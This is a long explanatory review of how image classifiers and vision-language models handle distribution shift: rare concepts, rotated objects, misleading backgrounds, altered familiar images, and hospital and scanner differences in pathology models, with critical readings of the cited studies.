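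A different network design may do this more efficiently. Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025) trained more than 5,000 models for *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*. They report that their own design, which builds in some separation between properties, improved accuracy on unseen combinations by 23.43% over standard networks. It needed 16% more parameters, compared with 600% more for keeping the properties fully separate. This supports the critics' view that new methods can help, but it doesn't show that they are necessary.

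Image generators have a similar weakness. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that, at every dataset size, accuracy on new combinations fell as the researchers withheld more combinations from training, and that spatial relations were affected most. Multimodal models also have trouble with combinations that contradict ordinary experience. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models scored around 30% when naming an object's colour in counterintuitive pictures. These models may answer from what is usually true instead of from the picture. But the test included models as old as Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it is a poor guide to the newest ones.

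### Counting concepts in web data

If success with combinations depends on how well a model knows the separate objects, rare objects are the weak point. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much rarity matters. They drew up a list of 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, mostly objects but also scenes and activities such as brushing teeth. Then they counted each concept in five web collections of 3 million to 400 million pictures:

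1. They indexed the words of every caption and looked up the captions that contained all the words of a concept's name.
2. They ran RAM++, an image-tagging program, on the pictures to find those that showed the concept.
3. They counted only the pictures that passed both checks.

The second check matters because captions are unreliable. In the Flickr collection YFCC-15M, 36% of the pictures shared no concept with their captions.

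For each of ten CLIP models, they grouped concepts of similar frequency and plotted the groups' average accuracy. The points lay close to a line when the frequency axis was logarithmic:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

Here b is the number of percentage points by which accuracy rises with each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency. Suppose b is 8 and concepts with 100 training pictures have an accuracy of 30%. Concepts with 1,000 pictures would then have an accuracy of 38%, and those with 10,000 would have 46%. An accuracy of 70% would correspond to 10 million pictures of a single concept. Udandarao and colleagues found the same kind of relation for 24 image generators, using ratings of the generated pictures instead of accuracy.

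A larger web crawl would not easily fix this, because more than two thirds of the concepts were very rare, and the same ones tended to be rare in every collection. The researchers picked the 290 rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and collected 130,000 new test pictures of them. On this test set, called "Let It Wag!", 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet.

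Udandarao and colleagues concluded that CLIP requires exponentially more data for steady improvement, and that its results are not "zero-shot" generalization. The second conclusion depends partly on how they define "zero-shot", which is as success on concepts absent from the training data. CLIP's developers used the term to mean success without training on images from the test's own dataset.

A more serious problem with the conclusion about data is that the line compares *different* concepts, so it does not show what happens when someone adds pictures of one concept. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognize, since a wormsnake resembles many other small snakes, while few things look like a pizza. If so, some of the slope reflects difficulty, and a thousand extra pictures of wormsnakes could help more or less than the line implies. The relation persisted when the researchers removed the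 50 million training pictures most similar to the test sets, and also in models trained entirely on artificial pictures, but neither control removes differences in difficulty between concepts. Settling the matter would require training models on datasets that differ only in the number of pictures of chosen concepts.

Even if the line does describe cause and effect, it is less discouraging than the title implies. Going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a wormsnake takes a tenfold larger crawl if the crawl is untargeted, but a search for wormsnakes needs to find only 900 more. And if CLIP can recombine objects as well as Wiedemer and colleagues found, developers need to collect more pictures of each rare object, but not of each of the far more numerous combinations.

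Larger models also did better on the rare concepts. Among these models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with 1.58 points on "Let It Wag!", which Udandarao and colleagues read as a sign that the gap was closing. The gap does narrow in percentage points, but equal gains on the logit scale would narrow it at a similar rate. A model with 80% on the easier test and 60% on the harder one would then gain 1.5 points on the harder test for every point on the easier one. The larger models may therefore simply be better overall, with no special improvement on rare concepts.

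### Familiar objects in strange positions

Unusual poses combine both problems, because upside-down fire engines are rare in web pictures even though fire engines and upside-down objects are not. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered three-dimensional models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus, and showed them to Inception-v3, an ImageNet network from Google. The network was right 83% of the time in common views, but its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3% in random poses.

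That figure exaggerates the effect of rotation, because the random poses also varied the object's position and distance, and the network did best when the object was close. But rotation alone, sometimes by as little as 8 to 10 degrees, could change a correct answer to a wrong one. Almost every pose that caused an error in Inception-v3 also caused one in AlexNet and ResNet-50. When the researchers added such poses to the training data, the network did not get much better at recognising other objects of the same classes, such as a different school bus.

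Larger training sets considerably improved recognition of objects in unusual poses. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 newer networks on 17 rendered objects that a ResNet-50 recognised easily when upright. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points when the objects were not upright. The best network, a version of EfficientNet-L2 trained on 300 million images, lost only 14.5 points. A network trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images did not beat it, perhaps because EfficientNet-L2 was also trained on artificially rotated images. All the networks did worst on objects rotated by 90 degrees, and even the best one misidentified a cannon at that angle as a harp.

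On videos filmed by people walking around real household objects, accuracy was only 5.2 points lower on average than on ImageNetV2 pictures of the same classes. For four networks trained on very large collections, it barely dropped. This is a milder test, though, because walking around an object rarely shows it upside down. The result agrees with the good performance of recent models on ObjectNet, whose objects also lie in odd positions.

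Abbas and Deny also combined rotation with a reduction in size. For most networks, accuracy under both changes was close to the product of the accuracies under each. A network that recognizes 80% of rotated objects and 90% of small ones would recognize about 72% of objects that are both. The two changes therefore cause errors more or less independently, and combining them causes no extra errors beyond that. But errors accumulate as more changes are combined. If the rule held for all 13 settings in Yuille and Liu's calculation of 10³⁹ images, which nobody has tested, a network that was right 95% of the time under each change alone would be right only 51% of the time under all 13.

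### People with two seconds and with 40 milliseconds

Neither study measured how well people do. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used 147 rendered pictures of 51 objects to test 24 people, five large vision networks and seven models that combine vision and language. The people and models chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. People first saw each picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that interrupts processing in the brain. Later they saw it again for as long as they liked, on average two seconds.

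| | Upright (%) | Rotated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

When people saw a rotated object for 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate as the vision networks, which process every picture in a fixed number of steps. Ollikka and colleagues take this as evidence that the brain needs extra processing to recognise an object in an odd pose. The jump in accuracy between 40 and 150 milliseconds supports this interpretation. The final rise to 98.9% is harder to interpret, because when viewing time was unlimited, people had already seen the picture once and could read the two names while looking at it.

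However, people in a hurry made different mistakes from the networks. The networks tended to fail on the same pictures as one another and often relied on details. They classified a stretcher as a matchstick, possibly because of its thin legs, while people noticed that its overall structure was wrong.

The networks' average of 67.1% underestimates their accuracy on random poses. The researchers chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because EfficientNet-L2 had misclassified them, and used its wrong guess as the second name. The five networks scored 54.2% on those pictures and 80.0% on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet-L2 got right. According to the paper, EfficientNet-L2 misclassifies about 14.5% of random poses, and weighting the two scores by that rate gives roughly 76%. That is still more than 20 points below the score of people with unlimited time.

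Gemini's result shows that the gap is not inherent in machine vision, but it is unclear what closed it. Google has not disclosed enough about the training data to tell whether it included more images of rotated objects. Gemini may even have trained on pictures of the three-dimensional models used to make the test, which were available online. Language alone does not explain the result, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also combine vision and language and did much worse.

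### Knowing what an object is and how it has turned

More recent tests of multimodal models mostly measure how well they perceive the rotation itself. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models detected that an object had turned in 84.2% of cases. On two tasks that required judging how far it had turned, they scored 37% and 39%, compared with 93% and 89% for people and 33% for guessing. Commercial models scored higher but showed the same pattern. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), the models tested did no better than chance at choosing which of four pictures showed an image turned by 180 degrees.

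The information is often present in the image network's output. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) examined four open models and found that the vectors from their image networks record an object's orientation to within about 3 degrees. But the information is spread over tens of thousands of features, which may make it hard for the language part of the model to use. The image networks keep orientation but only partially separate it from other properties.

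Newer models are better at some of this. *VISTA* (2026) includes a side test in which two OpenAI models had to identify the front of ten household appliances and 58 of their parts. GPT-4o (2024) was right in 56% of cases and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) in 93%. The test is small and narrow, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

Training on several views of the same scene may help more than training on more single pictures. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) asked models and more than 300 people to find the odd one out among pictures of three-dimensional shapes seen from different sides. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, DINOv2-Large, which learned from single pictures, scored 28.5 and people scored 78.9. VGGT, which uses DINOv2-Large as its first stage but learned from multiple views, scored 83.0. This supports a 2018 suggestion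 by Alcorn and colleagues that networks might gain more from better use of three-dimensional information than from training on more odd poses, although matching shapes is a different task from naming objects in unusual poses.

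## Animals in the wrong place: misleading backgrounds and habits of association

An upside-down fire engine is hard for a network to recognize because the object itself looks unfamiliar, but a network may also miss an ordinary-looking cow on a beach because it has learned to associate cows with grass. Yuille and Liu warned of errors caused by such associations, and pretraining on web images has not eliminated these errors. CLIP loses accuracy when animals appear in unusual places, and in 2025 leading multimodal assistants almost never detected the fifth leg on a five-legged dog.

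### How grass comes to stand for a cow

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels and trains on equal numbers of each. In the training pictures, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right for 95% of these pictures, and it is easy to learn because the ground often fills more of the picture than the animal. But a network that follows this rule will label a cow on a beach as a camel.

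One might expect the network to drop this rule once it has learned what cows look like. But the two cues together are more accurate than either alone, so training tends to keep both. Their combined effect is easiest to calculate with log-odds. Grass is 19 times as likely behind a cow as behind a camel, so the background contributes

ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

towards "cow" on grass and the same amount towards "camel" on sand. If background and shape vary independently for each kind of animal, their contributions add up:

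log-odds of "cow" = evidence from shape + evidence from background

With invented values for the shape evidence, 4 for a cow in plain view and 1 for a cow that is far away or half hidden, the probability of "cow" is:

| | Shape alone (%) | On grass (%) | On sand (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in plain view | 98 | 99.9 | 74 |
| Distant or half-hidden cow | 73 | 98 | 13 |

Grass helps a model recognize a distant cow in a pasture, but the same reliance on background makes it misidentify one on a beach because of the sand. For pictures from the training source, this is the best possible way to use the background, so neither training nor a test on held-out pictures from that source gives any reason to change it.

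Either of two changes would correct the error on the beach. If only 70% of the cows stood on grass and 70% of the camels on sand, the background would contribute just 0.85, and the network would rate the distant cow on the beach as slightly more likely to be a cow than a camel. Alternatively, the network could get better at recognising distant cows, which would raise the evidence from shape without changing the background's contribution.

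### New cameras and borrowed textures

The cow-on-the-beach example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, on photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

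A few photographs are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues used camera traps, each of which has a fixed background, for the main experiment. They trained a network on 13,553 pictures from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it at those places and at nine new ones in the same region. The error rate was 19% at the familiar places and 41% at the new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal cut these rates by about half, to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new places. Background is probably not the only cause, because the places also differed in lighting and type of camera.

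Adding more training pictures from the same places hardly improved accuracy at new places. Accuracy on cropped animals there was 80.6% with a quarter of the available training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training places from two to ten also made little difference, though the researchers expected the gap to narrow with many more.

An object's surface texture can also be a misleading cue. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos et al. (2018) repainted a photograph of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. A ResNet-50 labelled it an Indian elephant with 64% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three labels. People mostly classify such pictures by shape. The same architecture learned to rely on shape when it was trained on a repainted version of ImageNet in which texture no longer reliably predicted the label.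 Its reliance on texture therefore came from the training images, not from a fixed limit of the architecture.

### CounterAnimal

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) examined whether CLIP had learned similar associations from the web. They collected 300 to 800 photographs per animal from iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They tested one small CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on these photographs. For each animal where accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds, they put the photographs with the best background in an "easy" group and those with the worst in a "hard" group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow, for example, and 70.9% of those on grass. The test set, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals.

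This procedure selects backgrounds by CLIP's accuracy, not by how common they are. As a check, the researchers searched for each animal in LAION-5B, a larger web collection, and counted the backgrounds in the top 100 results. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list, and the hard one was more common for seven. Some counts are tiny, such as one flamingo in water and none against the sky.

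| Model | Training data | Easy group (%) | Hard group (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (chose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
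| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |

Training ViT-B/16 on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, which has a fifth as many pictures, reduced the drop by only one point. Stricter filtering helped more. The same network scored 11 points higher on the hard group when trained on DataComp-1B, about a billion pictures selected for quality, than when trained on the two billion pictures of LAION-2B. Larger networks also helped, and with LAION-2B the drop for the very large ViT-bigG/14 was roughly half that for ViT-B/16.

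Wang and colleagues report that larger models and better data also improve effective robustness. But much of the gain from model size is in general accuracy. On the logit scale, the gap between the two groups shrinks only from 0.88 for ViT-B/16 to 0.75 for ViT-bigG/14. That is roughly what we would expect if the larger model is much better at recognising the animal but the background still affects its predictions nearly as much.

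The researchers also concluded that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP, but the difference is small between models that do equally well on the easy group. ResNet-50 and the CLIP ViT-L/14 in the table score almost the same on both groups. Among models with about 85% on the easy group, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 got 75% on the hard group and three CLIP models got 70% to 73%. Even a tie is notable, because on drawings and on ObjectNet, CLIP does far better than otherwise equally accurate ImageNet models.

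### Letting an ImageNet model choose the groups

An obvious objection is that a CLIP model chose the hard backgrounds, so the test may be unfair to CLIP. Wang and colleagues checked this by repeating the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP:

| Model | Drop, groups chosen with CLIP (points) | Drop, groups chosen with ResNet-50 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
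| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 10.6 | 12.4 |

CLIP looks more robust than the ImageNet models on the new groups, so the objection is right that the ranking depends on which model is used to choose the groups. But it does not explain away CLIP's losses, because the two larger CLIP models lost about as much on the groups chosen with ResNet-50.

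Wang and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that web data and ImageNet contain different misleading associations. That is plausible, but the reversal would also appear if models in the same family tended to fail on the same photographs for any other reason. A fairer comparison tests each family on the groups selected using the other family's results. ResNet-50 then falls from 81.4% on the easy groups to 66.1% on the hard ones, and a CLIP model with the same easy score falls to 68.4%. On this evidence, neither kind of training has a clear advantage.

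### Changing only the background

A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, so it differs from a flamingo in water in pose and size as well as background. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to separate these possible causes of error by hiding one region of a photograph at a time from CLIP and measuring how much the photograph's match with the predicted name weakened. If hiding the background weakened the match most, they counted the error as caused by the background.

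By this measure, the background caused only 6.2% of CLIP's errors in CounterAnimal's easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. The CLIP model tested misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, so background-driven errors explain about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups. In most of its errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

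The method probably understates the effect of the background. In the cow example, sand can change the network's answer even when the network also uses the animal's shape, especially when two animals look alike. Agarwal and colleagues also ran a more direct test, which keeps the object and changes the background. They used an image-editing program to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, but it barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. People rated how well the edits preserved the objects at 4.86 out of 5, according to the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026). The editing may still have left flaws that affect a network but not a person.

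Waterbirds, the test set with deliberately mismatched birds and backgrounds, gives a similar result, although its images were not selected using CLIP. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. It recognised 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water.

ImageNet models have the same weakness. In one example from *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), adding noise to the background of loggerhead turtle pictures lowered accuracy by 74 points for ResNet-50, 54 for CLIP's ViT-B/32 and 31 for an ordinary ViT-B/32. Hiding the background can help. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues isolated the object before classifying it and got close to 100% on Waterbirds. But this requires finding the object first, and one of their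 two methods for doing that used the correct label, which would not be available in practice.

### Why a larger web collection keeps the association

In the cow example, how much the background contributes depends on the ratio of 95 to 5, not on the number of pictures. In the LAION-5B search results, 17 polar bears were on snow and one was on grass. If photographers keep the same habits, a sample five times as large would have about 85 on snow and five on grass, and snow would be just as good a clue. The larger sample makes the association more dependable, because a ratio that holds across millions of pictures cannot be a fluke, as it might be in 18.

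Training on captions does not stop image models from relying on backgrounds. Wang and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of CLIP with linear networks, that training links an object's name to its background when the two appear together often enough and the background is a strong signal. They also trained real CLIP models further on pictures of nine kinds of object, each of which had its own background colour about 80% of the time. Before this extra training, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 73% on pictures with the usual colours and 71% when the colours no longer matched. Afterwards it scored 98% and 21%. When the captions also named the background colour, the score on mismatched colours was only 2%, about the same as after ordinary training on labels. Random guessing would give 11%, so these models were using the colour to choose the wrong answer.

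A larger collection contains more exceptions, even if their share stays the same. If 5% of a million cow pictures show cows on sand, the network has 50,000 examples from which to learn what a cow looks like in an unusual place. A larger network may be better able to use them. *From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at rejecting pictures with misleading cues. But to weaken the background cue itself, developers have to change the proportions, for example by collecting more pictures of cows on beaches.

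### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

A familiar object can itself mislead a multimodal assistant. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals and to change logos, such as by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They also altered flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and made grids in which one cell broke the pattern. People checked the generated pictures and rejected unclear ones.

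The five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, answered every question about the original pictures correctly. They averaged 17% on the altered pictures, with 2% on animals' legs, 6% on logos and 26% on chess pieces. About three quarters of all their answers would have been correct for the familiar version. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

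The arithmetic is the same as for the cow, but the association is much stronger. If one dog picture in a million shows five legs, the log-odds against a fifth leg start at ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, and the evidence in the picture has to outweigh that. "Four" is almost always the right answer for a dog, so defaulting to it is less harmful in ordinary use than mistaking a cow for a camel. It would matter more to someone who uses an assistant to look for defects.

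Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image networks' output, and it judged the leg count correctly 95% of the time. This suggests that the output contained information about the extra legs and that the error arises later, in the language part of the model. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. For flags and boards, though, this sometimes changed the familiar design itself, so the gain does not come only from removing the surroundings.

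In two families of open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, the larger versions tended to be less accurate here than the smaller ones and gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often. Telling the models to rely only on the image helped very little. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some of the questions, but accuracy fell as the reasoning got even longer.

The problem persisted in models released later in 2025. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on original pictures and 15.1% on altered ones. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 94.4% and 13.0%. GPT-5 did better on altered pictures when asked whether an object was present, scoring 57.7%.

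Training on examples that break the association helps, but only narrowly so far. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen models to count legs on computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. The models' accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, but it improved less, and less consistently, on the other altered objects.

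## Hospitals, camera traps, satellites and homes: shifts met in use

Most of the tests so far use images of everyday objects and ImageNet's class names. Ecologists, pathologists and aid agencies use image models on other kinds of images, where the shift comes from a new camera, a new laboratory or a new country. Web pretraining has helped less on these tasks. CLIP shows no clear effective robustness on satellite images. Networks pretrained on very large collections of tissue slides still encode which hospital a slide came from, and this can change the prediction for a patient.

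### Six image tasks from the field

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets in which the test data come from a different place, time or group of people than the training data. Six consist of images:

| Task | What is new in the OOD test | Measure | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal in a camera-trap picture | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detect tumour in lymph-node tissue | Hospital | Accuracy (%) | 93.2 | 70.3 |
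| Name the land use in a satellite image | Year | Accuracy in the worst region (%) | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Estimate wealth from a satellite image | Country | Correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Find the heads of wheat in a field | Country | Accuracy (%) | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Name the genetic treatment of cells | Batch of experiments | Accuracy (%) | 39.8 | 29.9 |

For each species, the F1 score combines the share of its pictures that the model identifies with the share of the model's answers for that species that are right. Macro F1 averages these scores with equal weight, so rare species count as much as common ones.

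Pictures from a new source may be harder for any model. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, so any model will miss more heads there. For the last four tasks, Koh and colleagues therefore scored two models on pictures from the new source, one trained without such pictures and one trained on a mixture that included some. The gap between the two scores measures the effect of the shift separately from difficulty. For camera traps and hospitals, the ID score comes from other pictures taken at the training sites, so the gap could partly reflect a difference in difficulty. This hardly matters with more than 300 cameras divided at random, but it might with five hospitals.

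Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large performance drops for the benchmark, so it is not a representative sample of all shifts. They left out others, such as driving scenes from different locations, where the shift reduced performance only slightly.

They also tried three training methods designed for such shifts, which use camera, hospital or region labels to discourage a network from relying on features specific to one of them. None raised accuracy at the unseen hospital, where the three scored 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. On camera traps, the best of them gained 1.8 points. In their 2020 form, the new methods that the critics had asked for were little or no better than ordinary training on these tasks.

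### Camera traps and satellites after web pretraining

*Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports notably low accuracy for zero-shot CLIP on the WILDS tasks, and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports the same for camera traps and satellite land use. A few training examples per class help, but according to *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), both tasks remain hard.

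After full fine-tuning in *AutoFT* (2024), CLIP passed every earlier entry on the WILDS leaderboard for both tasks. The method had the advantage of up to 1,000 labelled images from a separate shifted set, which it used to choose its training settings. Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, which had worked so well on ImageNet's variants, brought only limited out-of-distribution gains. The best mixtures gave the fine-tuned model 80% to 90% of the weight, which is consistent with the zero-shot model adding little.

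A model can set a record OOD score without closing the gap with its in-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues fitted a last layer to CLIP and found that it stayed close to the line for ordinary models on satellite images, but was clearly off the line on CIFAR-10. They suggested that this was because the web holds far more pictures of cats and trucks than of land use seen from above. Ramanujan and colleagues found that on camera-trap images, fine-tuned CLIP models fall on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet. On these two tasks, CLIP's pretraining on 400 million captioned pictures therefore raised accuracy but gave no visible effective robustness beyond that of ImageNet pretraining.

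Adding relevant images did help. In the satellite task, adding images from the later years to the training mixture raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%. Accuracy was also lower in regions with fewer training images. One standard model in Koh and colleagues' paper correctly classified 55.3% of the recent images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, which has far fewer images in the training set.

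### Which hospital a slide came from

Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in different ways, although Yuille and Liu had expected medical images to be safe from distribution shift. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network trained from scratch scored 96.6% on new images from the three hospitals that supplied its training data, but 78.7% and 67.3% on images from two other hospitals.

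The first of these figures probably overstates the network's performance, because the dataset comes from only 50 slides and images from one slide look alike. *PRISM* (2026), which tests how eight pathology models transfer between the same five hospitals, tried to use separate slides for training and testing, but the share of tumour images then ranged from 0.1% to 83%. It therefore allows images from one slide in both sets and treats its ID scores as an upper bound. This overlap does not affect the scores at new hospitals.

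Since 2021, several groups have pretrained large networks on millions of unlabelled tissue images. Developers then fit a small classifier to the network's output for each diagnosis. The hope was that training on so many varied images would teach the networks to ignore which laboratory an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten such networks on 2,000 small images of five types of cancer from five medical centres. A simple classifier on the output of one network, Phikon-v2, identified the centre correctly for 99.3% of the images and the cancer type for 83.0%. Virchow2 was the only network for which an image's 50 nearest neighbours shared its cancer type more often than its centre.

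A larger test, PathoROB, followed in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. It covers 20 networks, 34 medical centres and about 100,000 images. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where part of the team works, reports that the hospital could be read from every network's output with 88% to 98% accuracy. PathoROB's main score looks at the nearest neighbours of each image. SO is the number that share its diagnosis but come from another hospital, and OS the number from the same hospital with another diagnosis:

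robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

If 60 neighbours are of the first kind and 40 of the second, the index is 0.6. A network that grouped images purely by diagnosis would score 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 networks.

These networks may keep the hospital's signature because of how they learn. Many methods for training without labels, such as SimCLR, train a network to match two altered copies of one picture. Both copies have the same stain, so recording the stain helps the network match them.

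Scale has had mixed effects. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness among PathoROB's networks, which supports the case for larger collections. The number of parameters matters less. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) grouped images by appearance and tested twelve pathology networks on groups unlike those in the training data. The better large and mid-sized networks lost about 0.07 of AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, while some smaller networks and ordinary ResNets lost up to 0.36. Increasing the number of parameters beyond about 600 million brought no further gain. The groups are not real hospitals, so these results are only a rough guide to the losses at a new hospital.

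### From signature to wrong diagnosis

A network can encode which hospital an image came from without making mistakes because of it, just as CLIP can tell a sketch from a photograph and still recognise a teapot in either. The harm depends on how the final classifier uses this information.

De Jong and colleagues tested a classifier that copies the label of the nearest images. When it named the wrong cancer, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. By chance, 20% would have come from the same centre as the test image. For Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbour came from the same centre more than 95% of the time. A trained classifier might do better, because it can give less weight to the features that encode the stain.

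Training does little to make a model ignore which hospital a slide came from if the hospital predicts the diagnosis. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) varied this link using slides from two hospitals. It measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 if both hospitals have the same mix of diagnoses and 1 if the hospital determines the diagnosis. For example, V is 0.6 if each hospital supplies half the slides and 80% of the slides from one and 20% from the other are malignant. The study kept the number of training slides the same and always used test slides with a V of 0.

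Accuracy on the test slides fell as V rose in training, across all kinds of networks and datasets. With the more robust of two methods for combining a slide's images, average accuracy across four datasets and all values of V tested ranged from 67.3% for a network called KAIKO to 85.0% for CONCH. Guessing gives 50%. The average includes the extreme setting, V = 1, which is unfair because a network cannot use the training labels to tell the disease from the hospital, but that setting counts for only an eighth of the average.

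CONCH and KEEP, the two networks also trained on text, encoded the least information about which hospital an image came from. BIFOLD reports the same advantage for PathoROB's vision-language models. This is surprising because Fang and colleagues found that captions add almost nothing to CLIP's robustness. Perhaps a pathologist's text describes the disease and not the stain, but the networks also differ in their training images, and KEEP scored lowest of all six on one of the four datasets.

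Some real collections contain links between site and diagnosis. The Cancer Genome Atlas has slides from more than 140 institutions, but each site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the code identifies the diagnosis.

A model's prediction for a patient can also change when the slide is scanned on a different machine. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, used eight pathology networks to predict survival in bowel cancer. For 2,875 patients, they had one slide from a British laboratory and another that a Norwegian laboratory had stained and scanned on five machines. Six of the networks put an average of 9% to 15% of patients in a different class when given a different version, and the other two did so for about 18% and 25%. The two slides come from different cuts through the tumour, so some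 of the disagreement may reflect real differences in the tissue, but the five scans of one slide all show the same tissue.

Direct tests of diagnosis have found smaller accuracy losses than the early hospital experiments did. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compared seven networks on 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour. The pathology networks beat an ordinary ResNet-50, but even the best lost 6–10% accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a few outside slides to the classifier's training data removed much of the loss.

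### Pairs of scans

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) presents a remedy called SPECTRA. It uses a public collection of 46 human tissue types, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. At each step, the network receives 900 spots of tissue in two of these stain and scanner combinations and has to match each spot in one to the same spot in the other. All 900 candidates share a stain and a scanner, so the network can only use the tissue itself to find the match.

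PathoROB's index rose for all seven networks tested after no more than 200 such steps. Phikon-v2 went from 0.470 to 0.836 and Virchow2 from 0.861 to 0.909. The researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop, so these gains may be slightly too high. But the average score on 38 separate classification tasks also rose for every network.

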